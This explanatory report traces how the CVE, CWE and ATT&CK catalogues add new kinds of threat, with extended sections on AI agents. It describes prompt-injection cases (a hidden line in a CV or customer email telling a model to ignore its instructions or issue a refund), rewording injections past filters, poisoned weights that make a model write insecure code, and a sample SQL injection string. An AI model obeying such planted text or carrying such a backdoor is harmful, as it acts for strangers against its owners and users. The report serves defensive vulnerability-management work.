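# How security threat taxonomies have been kept current, and what this means for AI agents

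## What CVE, CWE and ATT&CK record, and what AI agents add

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and ATT&CK are public catalogues of computer security problems. CVE gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product, CWE names the types of mistake that lead to such flaws, and ATT&CK names the methods attackers use. MITRE, a US non-profit that operates research centres for the federal government, started all three. Such a catalogue is also called a taxonomy, which is a maintained public list that names and defines threats, weaknesses or vulnerabilities and shows how they relate to one another. Taxonomies need regular updates because new products can be attacked in new ways. AI agents, in which a language model carries out actions as well as writing text, are a recent example, and MITRE (with ATLAS) and the volunteer-based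 OWASP foundation now keep separate lists for AI.

### One flaw in three catalogues

In February 2026 three researchers found a flaw in WowStore, an add-on for web shops built with WordPress. The search function put a visitor's text into a database query without first making it safe. According to Wordfence's *WowStore* (2026), the notice from the security company that handled the report, an attacker with no account on the site could add their own database queries and extract sensitive information. Every version up to 4.4.3 had the flaw, and version 4.4.4 fixed it.

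This is an SQL injection, after SQL, the language in which programs query databases. A much simplified shop might look up a product like this, with the last word supplied by the visitor:

`SELECT * FROM products WHERE visible = 1 AND name = 'kettle'`

The quotation marks show the database where the visitor's text begins and ends. A visitor who types `kettle' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early, and the query becomes:

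`SELECT * FROM products WHERE visible = 1 AND name = 'kettle' OR 'a'='a'`

Because "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every row, so the database returns the whole table, including hidden products. The data the visitor entered has become part of the command.

The WowStore flaw has the identifier CVE-2026-2579. Wordfence could assign this identifier because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE programme allows to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. The full record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) republishes, gives the affected versions, the finders, links to three lines of the add-on's source code, and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The score reflects that the attack works over the internet, is easy, needs no account, and exposes data without altering it. CVE counts vulnerabilities, meaning particular flaws in particular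 products that an attacker could exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can use to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or more loosely as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy.

A weakness is a type of mistake, independent of any one product. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines it as a condition in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The WowStore record is labelled CWE-89, as are SQL injection flaws in other programs. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes the mistake as building an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. It also works through the quotation-mark trick and lists remedies.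 The most useful remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so that the text can only fill the gap. MITRE considers lists of forbidden characters much less effective, because attackers find ways round them.

ATT&CK describes the same event from the attacker's side. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, a technique as how the attacker pursues that goal, and a procedure as a specific way someone has carried out the technique. An intruder who entered a company's network through the WowStore search function would be using MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), technique T1190, under the tactic "Initial Access". The entry lists groups that have used SQL injection this way, including APT28, APT39 and Axiom. The technique also covers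 much else, including misconfigured servers and flaws in routers. It is therefore much broader than CWE's weakness, and someone has to keep track of which weaknesses belong to which techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application*, for instance, maps SQL injection and ten other entries from VERIS, a vocabulary for describing security incidents, to that technique.

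When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed the WowStore flaw on 17 March 2026, it recorded no exploitation, but other online shops have been attacked. SC Media's *Online stores hit with PrestaShop zero day attacks* describes how attackers used an SQL injection flaw in the PrestaShop platform to create a file on the shop's server, which they used to add fake payment forms to the checkout page and collect card details. CVE exists to prevent confusion about which flaw is meant, but the report lists this one as CVE-2022-36408, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2022-31181* (2022) appears to cover the same flaw. Both give 1.6.0.10 as the first affected version.

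### Who uses the catalogues

The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) says an identifier is valuable because it lets two people or two tools confirm that they are referring to the same vulnerability. Most of its practical uses follow from that. A scanner compares the software installed on a machine with the versions in CVE records, so it matches a shop still running WowStore 4.4.3 to CVE-2026-2579. A patch management tool can then link the same identifier to the update that removes the flaw. Incident responders, monitoring products, researchers and policy makers also use the records.

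Governments use CVE identifiers to set deadlines for fixing flaws. In 2026 CISA added an SQL injection flaw in WordPress itself to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-60137 Detail* (2026) gives the listing date as 21 July and the due date as two weeks later. A month earlier, CISA (2026) had ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. Under the order, a flaw's priority depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control it would yield. CISA enters its judgement on the last three in the CVE record. For WowStore, it entered "none" for exploitation, "yes" for automation and "partial" for control.

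The same system also affects government procurement. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, made matching rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), noted that in the directive CISA does not bind contractors directly but tells agencies to review their contracts with them.

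CWE serves people who want to avoid making the mistake in the first place. Because CVE records carry CWE labels, MITRE can work out which weaknesses cause the most trouble. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) draws on 39,080 CVE records, and SQL injection comes second in the resulting ranking, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). CISA's notice on the ranking, also titled *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), advises developers to use the list to set priorities, security teams to test against it, and procurement managers to measure vendors by it. The ranking's accuracy depends on how accurately the CVE records are labeled.

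ATT&CK is mainly used for detection. For example, Datadog's application monitoring service includes a ready-made alarm for successful attacks, *SQL injection exploited*, which is tagged with T1190. An analyst who sees the tag knows that the intruder is probably at the start of an operation and can look for what usually comes next. To detect the technique, MITRE advises looking for odd requests to a public page, followed by a burst of server errors, the web server starting a command shell, and then an outbound connection to an unfamiliar machine. This kind of detection doesn't require knowing which flaw the attacker used, so it can work against flaws that have no CVE identifier yet.

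### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. The model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools (search the web, read a file, send an email). When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the task is finished.

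Suppose the owner of the web shop has an agent answer customers' emails. The agent needs access to the mailbox and the order database, and perhaps permission to issue refunds. It gets these through delegated credentials, meaning passwords or access tokens that let it act in the owner's name. It may have a memory, meaning notes it saves in one session and reads in a later one. It may also pass part of the work to another agent, and the first agent's model then reads the answer as part of its input. Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program that offers tools over MCP also supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads as part of its input too.

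So text from customers, strangers' web pages, old notes, other agents and toolmakers all arrives in the same place as the owner's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text directly into a chat or, without any access to the system, leave it where the system will find it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect kind. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. In the web shop, a customer's email might contain a hidden line asking for a refund.

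This clearly resembles the search field example, and the problem is older than both. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) gives the earlier example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could send commands to the switch by whistling. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Parameterised queries protect databases in much the same way, by keeping commands separate from data.

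Language models have no separate channel for instructions. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. Developers can label the untrusted parts, or train the model to give the developer's instructions priority, and both make attacks harder. But David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. If the confusion is permanent, it makes sense to limit what the deputy can do, using ordinary software that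 the model cannot override. One rule, which David C takes from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only a party's privileges while it is reading that party's text. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could not issue refunds.

The rule would prohibit much of what people want agents to do. The usual examples of useful access are mailboxes, files and calendars, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists all three as places where an injection can lead to data exposure or unauthorised actions.

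Attackers also use agents, and the existing catalogues cover this well. The ATT&CK entry for T1190 lists two campaigns in which intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack internet-facing systems, one of them at Mexico's federal tax authority. The technique is the same whether a person or an agent sends the malicious request, so MITRE was able to add the cases as further examples.

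Attacks in which the agent is the victim are harder to record in CVE. The WowStore flaw was in identifiable lines of code, a new version removed it, and a scanner can look for the old version number. The shop's email agent is susceptible because of its model, attackers can reach it because anyone can write to its mailbox, and the size of the loss depends on the permissions its owner granted. It is not obvious which product has the flaw, or what a repaired version would be. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to decide on an identifier solely because a product is or is not AI, so flaws involving agents can still receive identifiers, but the CNA has to judge those questions itself.

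### Measuring lag

Lag is the time from the first public demonstration of a kind of threat to its first dedicated entry in a given catalogue. The end is usually easy to establish because entries carry dates, but the start is a matter of judgement. For example, the WowStore record appeared 38 days after the researchers found the flaw, but only about 14 hours after Wordfence disclosed it. Lag could also be counted from the first known harm, but according to CISA's assessment that March, there had been none.

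The time a catalogue takes to add a kind of threat can be counted from the first paper showing that an attack is possible, the first working exploit against a real product, or the first victim, and these dates can be years apart. Counting from the paper makes every catalogue look slow and includes attacks that nobody may ever use. If the count starts at the first victim, the catalogue looks better than it is, because the period in which a warning would have done the most good is left out. The choice of date also favours some catalogues over others. MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public reports of incidents, adding research on new techniques where these are close to what attackers commonly do, so a long interval between the first paper and an ATT&CK entry may only mean that attackers had not yet taken up the idea. Some delays also reflect the age of the catalogue. Researchers described SQL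 injection in the 1990s, and most of the gap before CWE could list it exists because CWE was not released until 2006, according to MITRE's *History*.

An entry can also be added too soon. According to David C, people first reported prompt injection as a form of command execution and only later saw that the problem was more fundamental. An entry based on that first understanding would have led developers to the remedies for command injection, such as filtering out dangerous input. These work badly for a model because an attacker can rephrase the same request in endless ways.

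Some CWE entries that seemed clear at the time were really lists of several weaknesses that the public took for one. The CWE Glossary calls such an entry a "loose composite" and notes that the term was more common in CWE's early years. One example is "insecure temporary file". The file might have the wrong permissions, or two programs might race to use it, and the repairs differ. An entry added early can also duplicate an existing one. CWE already lists the confused deputy as CWE-441. A new entry for agents that misuse their credentials on a stranger's behalf might name something new, if the confusion really is permanent, or it might give the same mistake a second label. In that case, some analysts would use the old label and others the new one, and each count would be too low.

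## How CVE decides what counts as a vulnerability

Several hundred CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), rather than a central office, rule on most of the flaws that enter CVE. They include software companies, open-source projects, national response teams and bug bounty firms, and they work from a common set of rules. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. It distinguishes between what a CNA must, should and may do, and most of its instructions on what counts as a vulnerability are "should" instructions.

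### From a report to a record

Suppose a company sells an agent that answers customers' emails for web shops, and a researcher finds that a hidden line in an email can make the agent issue a refund. The researcher first has to work out whom to tell. Each CNA has a published scope, such as all the products of one supplier, and the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Here that could be the company that sells the agent or the company that trained the model inside it, and either could plausibly send the researcher to the other.

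If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that recruits, trains and supervises other CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must get another CNA to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. This will often be a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, that handles flaws outside every other CNA's scope. Daniel Larson of CISA said at a forum in July 2026 that this job has become hard, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects with no obvious CNA, and the CNAs of last resort may have to rule on them with incomplete technical information.

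Whoever handles the report then has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability. The basic test is whether the flaw has a security impact, by giving an attacker more access, making a system less available or breaking some other security policy. The email agent's flaw meets this test because a stranger who can trigger refunds has gained access.

Configuration complicates the decision. If the shop's owner turned on automatic refunds and the manual explained the danger, the CNA should not call the result a vulnerability. If the agent came with refunds turned on and the manual didn't mention it, the CNA should. The CVE Program's 2024 rules had one sentence on insecure defaults. The 2026 version has a set of instructions, and CNAs now have to make a reasonable effort to understand the default settings. This could matter a great deal for agents because so much depends on their permissions.

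Many suppliers also put a filter in front of the model to catch injections. Under the 2026 rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not count as a vulnerability, unless the method is "fundamentally ineffective" or someone made a specific mistake in building it. (The 2024 version had a different exception, for products that explicitly claim to detect a pattern and then miss it.) So a researcher who rewords an injection until the filter misses it has probably not found a vulnerability in the filter. They could still argue that filtering is fundamentally ineffective against prompt injection, and David C's point about endless rephrasing would support them. The refund is a security impact whether or not the filter has a vulnerability.

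If a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability, it should assign the identifier so that people have a name for the issue while they debate it. If a consensus then forms around such a "vulnerability-like" issue, the programme must consider changing its rules. CVE can therefore include a new kind of threat before people agree how to classify it, which neither CWE nor ATT&CK can easily do.

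The number of identifiers depends on whether flaws can be fixed independently. Suppose the researcher finds a second trick, which makes the agent reveal another customer's address. If the supplier could fix either flaw without fixing the other, the CNA should give them separate identifiers. If the CNA can't tell whether that's possible, it should assign only one. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one identifier.

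The finished record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, describe the flaw and its type (preferably with a CWE label), and link to a public source. Since August 2026, the CNA has been allowed to leave the type blank if it can't yet determine it, which is sensible for unfamiliar kinds of flaw. The CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the identifier and must do so within 72 hours.

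Anyone may dispute the result. CNAs can reject a published record, merge it with another or split it. If the parties can't agree, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and some records remain disputed permanently. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October record one suggestion that a group with several perspectives make final rulings. Other participants preferred to keep showing both views and let users judge by their own circumstances.

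### From a board vote to several hundred CNAs

In 1999 the process was much simpler. An Editorial Board voted on each candidate, MITRE wrote every description, and a record contained an identifier, a short description and a reference. The CVE Program counts 321 records for that year.

The first limit CVE reached was its identifier format, which had four digits after the year and so allowed only 9,999 identifiers a year. In 2014 the programme moved to a format with no fixed length, which made room for identifiers like CVE-2026-60137, the WordPress flaw with the two-week deadline. Many products and websites had the four-digit format built in and needed updating.

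Adding digits to the identifiers did not reduce the work of writing the records. MITRE was still assigning nearly all identifiers, and by about 2016 researchers faced a backlog and long waits, which some open-source developers still hold against the programme. In October 2016 the programme began requiring CNAs to publish their own records, reasoning that the people closest to a product know most about its flaws and that no single organisation could do all the work.

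| Year | Records published | CNAs | Share from CNAs of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,457 | 24 | 100% |
| 2017 | 14,644 | 78 | 50% |
| 2020 | 18,364 | 144 | 42% |
| 2023 | 28,961 | 354 | 21% |
| 2024, to 30 September | 28,392 | 408 | 16% |

These are the programme's own figures, and elsewhere the same anniversary report gives 45 CNAs for 2016. Even so, they show a clear increase, with output more than doubling in one year. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, a board member, recalled that reserving an identifier used to take days or weeks and now takes seconds.

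The drawback is that a supplier is now usually the first to decide whether its own product has a vulnerability. The programme's founders acknowledge that some organisations still hesitate to disclose flaws because they fear how customers will react. The 72-hour limit and the CNAs of last resort are the main safeguards against this, but they work best once a flaw is public. Before that, a researcher whose report the supplier rejects has to go through the dispute process.

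### Cloud services and the 2024 rules

CVE developed around software that customers install and update themselves. When a cloud provider fixes a flaw on its own servers, its customers may not need to do anything. An identifier for such a flaw doesn't help anyone patch, but customers can learn from it that someone might have seen their data, and outsiders can get some idea of the provider's security record.

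The programme addressed this in version 4.0 of the CNA rules, which took effect on 8 August 2024. Work had begun in mid-2022, and the CVE Program (2024) said it wanted rules it could change in small steps. In *CNA Rules Version 4.0 update and impact to glibc CNA?*, O'Donell (2024) told fellow maintainers of glibc, a basic Linux library, about the two changes the programme considered the biggest. CNAs must not use the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, and a CNA of last resort can step in when a CNA declines to assign one.

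The rule on types of technology lists cloud, on-premises, artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. The programme has since amended the rules twice, in May 2025 and August 2026, without changing this one.

Cloud providers still have a good deal of freedom. A CNA should disclose a flaw and give it an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act, but as O'Donell pointed out, the CNA itself judges what harm is significant. A provider that quietly repairs its servers can conclude that neither condition applies. If it does publish a record covering only hosted services, it must tag the record as such. In December 2024 the board proposed a conference panel with Google, Microsoft and possibly Amazon on how open providers should be about such flaws (CVE Program, 2024). By January it was using the term "no-action CVEs" for identifiers given to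 flaws that customers can't do anything about.

### AI under the same rules

CVE could therefore admit flaws in AI products without adding a new category. But CNAs lacked advice on how to apply the general tests to these flaws, and the programme has been slow to provide it. In early 2025, its AI working group surveyed opinion on which AI cases should get an identifier. The CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed", and the group was still trying to agree on what to call a model, a system, an architecture and a parameter.

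The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January record general agreement to publish a blog post with the group's findings and recommendations before issuing formal guidance, partly so that the guidance would not surprise anyone. The post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", appeared on 18 February, and the group began collecting comments from CNAs and other groups working on AI.

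By October 2025 the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. It covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which a program runs hidden code while loading a model file. The group told the board that most of the problems come from how products apply AI models, and fewer from the models. Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits, and hadn't decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

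The rules that took effect almost eleven months later contain no test specific to AI, and the playbook does not appear in the notes of the July 2026 forum, which was about using AI to find flaws. Two years after the type-of-technology rule came into force, a CNA with a prompt injection report still had to interpret rules written for ordinary software. Any CNA could have assigned an identifier from the start, but the guidance has lagged, so two CNAs may treat the same problem differently.

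Companies also set their own rules for assigning CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025), itself a CNA, generally assigns them for flaws in software it distributes but generally not for flaws on its own servers. It reserves them for exploitable and important issues. In its guidance for a pilot with frontier AI companies, the CVE Program instead wants an identifier for every qualifying public disclosure, regardless of severity. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its maker's rules), hallucinations and policy bypasses, which the company asks people to report through separate AI safety channels.

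OpenAI sorts problems by the kind of behaviour involved, while CVE looks at the consequences. The two approaches often give the same result. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write something offensive gives nobody access to anything, so it would probably fail CVE's test too. But a similar prompt hidden in an email could make an agent hand over files. OpenAI doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so readers could class this as either a security flaw or a policy bypass. Either way, OpenAI generally wouldn't assign an identifier if the agent runs only on its servers. A researcher who publishes the flaw can still take it to a Root, because a CNA that announces in advance what it won't assign has already given up its right of first refusal.

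### Whether models should have identifiers

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against giving models CVE identifiers. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until other software loads it, and NVIDIA argues that the vulnerabilities are in that other software. It compares the model to a database targeted by blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts the contents one bit at a time. The database works as intended, and the mistake is in the application that let the attacker's query through.

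Before giving a model a CVE identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Most known attacks don't qualify. Copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries exploits a service that doesn't limit them. Getting a model to repeat its training data exploits a tendency that models share, and the operator can reduce the risk by monitoring queries. Deserialization bugs are in the loading software or the file format, and a safer format removes them.

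NVIDIA is probably right about most current reports. The working group's finding supports this, although the minutes give no figures. *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from MITRE's CWE, also notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses that occur in most kinds of software.

The argument is weaker as a general principle, because NVIDIA assumes a narrower definition of a vulnerability than CVE's. NVIDIA describes CVE as a way of tracking discrete, fixable weaknesses, but CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. CVE's definition also includes "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy. CWE's editors similarly count insecure behaviour as a weakness whether it comes from code, configuration or, as in AI, data.

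Some flaws are in a single set of weights. For example, someone might poison a model's training data so that a certain phrase makes it write insecure code, and twenty companies might then build programming tools on that model. Each company could block the phrase in its own tool, but the next company to download the model would still get the flaw. Giving each tool's flaw a separate identifier would also hide their common cause. CVE avoids this for software libraries by having products with the same vulnerable code share an identifier, and weights that many products reuse are much like a shared library.

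NVIDIA accepts that deliberately backdoored weights may deserve an identifier, though it thinks checks on where data and files come from often work better. The CVE rules also allow identifiers for products that someone has modified to be malicious. There seems to be little reason to limit the exception to deliberate acts. NVIDIA excludes other misbehaviour because the model is only applying its weights as trained, but a backdoored model does that too. If a model learned the same dangerous response by accident, its users would need the same warning.

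CVE also has a precedent for identifying something more abstract than a product. CVE-2004-2761 concerns MD5, an algorithm once common in digital signatures. The programme cites it as an example of how growing computing power can turn an accepted method into a vulnerability.

People who want identifiers for models disagree on where to put them. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database, where each entry would have an "AI-CVE" number and details of the affected model or system. It also proposes an AI bill of materials listing a system's components and dependencies, so that a company could check whether its products contained the flawed model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours bringing new AI vulnerability standards into established frameworks such as CVE.

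StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* opposes an earlier CISA suggestion that developers track model flaws with something like CVE. It argues that CVE is already noisy and that AI systems would make it noisier because they are non-deterministic. The objection about non-determinism has some force, since an injection may work on one attempt in ten, while a CVE record can only list a version as affected, unaffected or unknown. Hosted models are also hard to track, because a company can change a model without renaming it. Downloadable weights are easier, because anyone can identify the exact file by its checksum.

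Prompt injection is the hardest case, and the comparison with SQL doesn't resolve it because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The CVE rules cover products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. If the other product can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely must have its own identifier. If it can't, a single identifier must cover them all. A CNA that can't tell whether a secure way exists should assign separate identifiers.

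Whether a language model can be used securely depends on what the agent is for. An email agent that can't issue refunds or look up other customers is fairly safe even if its model obeys a stranger, so a supplier that gives it those powers without any check has made its own mistake, which it can fix. This supports NVIDIA's position. But an agent that has to read strangers' messages and act on private data may have no secure design. A single identifier would then have to cover every language model from every company, so it would identify a type of weakness, which is what CWE is for.

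## How a new kind of weakness gets into CWE

CWE began as an attempt to sort CVE records by the mistakes behind them. The CVE team at MITRE had kept rough groupings since 1999, but companies selling tools that check code for errors needed finer ones to describe what their tools could find. In 2005 MITRE arranged more than 1,500 CVE records under 290 types of weakness, fault and flaw, and called the result the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, or PLOVER.

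At the time, people in software security had no agreed vocabulary. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, a September 2026 report, describes how similar problems went by different names, and how some names described an attack or its result instead of the condition that made the attack possible. MITRE combined PLOVER with lists from researchers and tool makers and put the first public draft of CWE online on 15 March 2006. Version 1.0 followed in September 2008.

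A CWE entry takes more work than a CVE record. A CNA can describe one flaw in one product within a day, but CWE's editors have to work out what a family of flaws has in common, how it differs from the roughly 950 weaknesses already on the list, and what a developer could do about it.

### Pillars, classes, bases and variants

CWE arranges weaknesses in a tree, with the most abstract, called pillars, at the top. The SQL injection in WowStore belongs to the pillar "Improper Neutralization" (CWE-707), which covers failures to make data safe before another component receives it. Below the pillar are classes, which are still independent of any language or technology. SQL injection (CWE-89) is a base, a weakness specific enough for its entry to give particular methods of detection and prevention. A variant below it (CWE-564) covers the same mistake in programs that use Hibernate, a Java library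 for working with databases.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gives a rule of thumb for telling the levels apart. A class typically specifies one or two aspects of the mistake, such as the behaviour or the resource involved. A base specifies two or three, and a variant three to five, which may include the programming language. The ranges overlap at two and three, so the editors have some discretion.

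CWE also contains categories, which group weaknesses with something in common, and views, which select entries for a purpose or an audience, such as hardware designers or C programmers. Neither is a weakness, so CNAs must not use them to label vulnerabilities. The preferred label is usually a base.

The level of abstraction matters for a new kind of threat because an entry that is too abstract gives developers little to act on, while one that is too specific may not outlast the product it describes. CWE still has entries for unsafe ActiveX controls, an old Microsoft technology for web pages. An entry about tool descriptions in MCP could become outdated in the same way if developers move to another standard.

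### From submission to release

Anyone can propose a weakness through a public repository. The history of CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, shows what can happen next. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, republishes that history in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*.

Two contributors, with the usernames Manjesh24 and JosephTLucas, submitted proposals on 27 March and 22 August 2023, and MITRE eventually used parts of both. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian sent the main submission on 21 June 2024. CWE's AI Working Group then commented on many parts of it over several meetings. The group's contribution is dated 13 September. MITRE published the entry in version 4.16 on 19 November 2024.

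Since publication, MITRE has changed the entry's references, examples and relations to other entries in four releases, most recently in October 2026. The entry's status is still "Incomplete". This is a reasonable way to handle a threat that people are still learning about, because analysts can use the label while the editors improve the text.

The working groups supply knowledge that MITRE's own editors may lack. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, participants in CVE and CWE set up the AI group to find and fix gaps in the coverage of AI weaknesses. A single entry can take a lot of work. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) credits 26 people, from universities and companies including Intel, Siemens and NXP, with work on CWE-1461, an entry from a hardware group. It covers chips that behave differently once built than they did in simulation. AI helped draft parts of the work, and experts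 reviewed and edited it.

### Two lags

On 3 January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, vulnerabilities that affected most of the processors then in use. To save time, a processor carries out some instructions before determining whether the program needs them. If the program doesn't need them, the processor discards the results, but this discarded work, called transient execution, leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out secret data from those traces by timing later reads.

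CVE had identifiers for these flaws from the start, but CWE covered only software. In March 2018 MITRE partly filled this gap with CWE-1037, which describes the problem from the programmer's side, as processor optimisations that remove or alter a security check the programmer wrote. The list did not serve chip designers until CWE 4.0 extended it beyond software in February 2020, as CISA announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2020). That December MITRE added 20 more hardware weaknesses.

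Version 4.14, released at the end of February 2024, added the four detailed entries. CWE-1420 covers the exposure of sensitive information during transient execution in general. The other three cover specific causes: structures inside the processor that several programs share (CWE-1421), incorrect forwarding of data (CWE-1422), and shared predictors, which guess what a program will do next (CWE-1423). The CWE Program, the MITRE team that runs the catalogue, thanked Intel, AMD, Arm and others for helping to prepare the release.

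The lag before these entries appeared was just over six years. CWE took about 26 months to include hardware weaknesses at all and another four years to describe this kind of flaw in detail. The lag is shorter if earlier related entries count. MITRE's comparison of recent versions lists CWE-1342, on information left in a processor's internal state after transient execution. Its number falls between those of a view added in December 2020 and a hardware list for 2021, so it probably dates from 2021. The lag would be three to four years counting to that entry, or less than three months counting to CWE-1037.

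Prompt injection took 26 months. Simon Willison gave it its name on 12 September 2022, shortly after Riley Goodside had demonstrated it publicly on the model GPT-3, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) covers the release that contained the entry. The 799 days in between divide as follows:

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| From the name to the first public submission | 196 |
| From the first submission to the main one | 452 |
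| From the main submission to publication | 151 |

More than half of the lag came after someone had proposed an entry. The history doesn't record what the editors did with the two early proposals. They may have been too rough to use, or MITRE may have had nobody to develop them. The release announcements make the second explanation fairly plausible. The CWE Program didn't include the AI Working Group among the groups it thanked for version 4.14 in February 2024, but it did thank the group for version 4.15 in July. Once the main submission arrived and the group could discuss it, publication took five months.

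Hardware weaknesses could be added only after CWE changed its scope, whereas prompt injection fitted under an existing class, command injection (CWE-77). Using that class probably saved time, but it also tied the new entry to the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, which David C considers misleading.

The entry may also not cover indirect prompt injection, the form of the attack that matters most for agents. Its description includes data from outside sources such as Wikipedia, but under its labelling guidance a different entry might be needed where the prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. If it does need its own entry, the lag is already longer than it was for prompt injection as a whole.

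CNAs have used CWE-1427 anyway. GCVE lists a GitLab flaw from October 2026 with that label, in which a user with an account could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make it run commands. A flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent, involving the code that loads documents into its memory, has the same label. The CNA also labeled that flaw CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, which may describe the mistake better. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, though the count depends on how carefully CNAs choose their labels.

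### The AI entries so far

CWE has four weaknesses that it treats as specific to AI:

| Entry | Level | The mistake | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | A recognition system fails to detect or handle inputs altered to fool it | 2018 |
| CWE-1426 | Base | A product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | July 2024 |
| CWE-1427 | Base | A product builds prompts so that the model can't tell user input from the developer's instructions | November 2024 |
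| CWE-1434 | Base | A model's settings produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | September 2025 |

The oldest entry dates from when the typical AI product classified images or sound. An attacker might, for example, alter a few pixels to make the system misclassify a stop sign. MITRE made major changes to this entry in April 2025. The newest entry concerns settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The CWE Program (2025) thanked the AI Working Group for help with the release that added the newest entry.

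These are mistakes in building or configuring a product that contains a model. None of them mentions memory, tools or delegation to other agents. An agent's developer can still use CWE-1426, because a request to call a tool is a model output that the surrounding program should check. But its definition doesn't cover what makes a tool call dangerous.

In April 2026 MITRE gathered the AI-related entries into a view, which contained 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Four are in the table, and the other 13 are general weaknesses that often occur in AI products, including path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the intended folder), missing authorisation and the deserialization bugs that affect model files. This split is consistent with the editors' opinion that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't measure how common each mistake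 is, because a view only lists types of weakness.

The sorting is still slightly inconsistent. MITRE defines the second group as weaknesses that also appear frequently in products without AI, but in version 4.20 that group includes the three newer entries on generative AI. The editors expect to update the view often.

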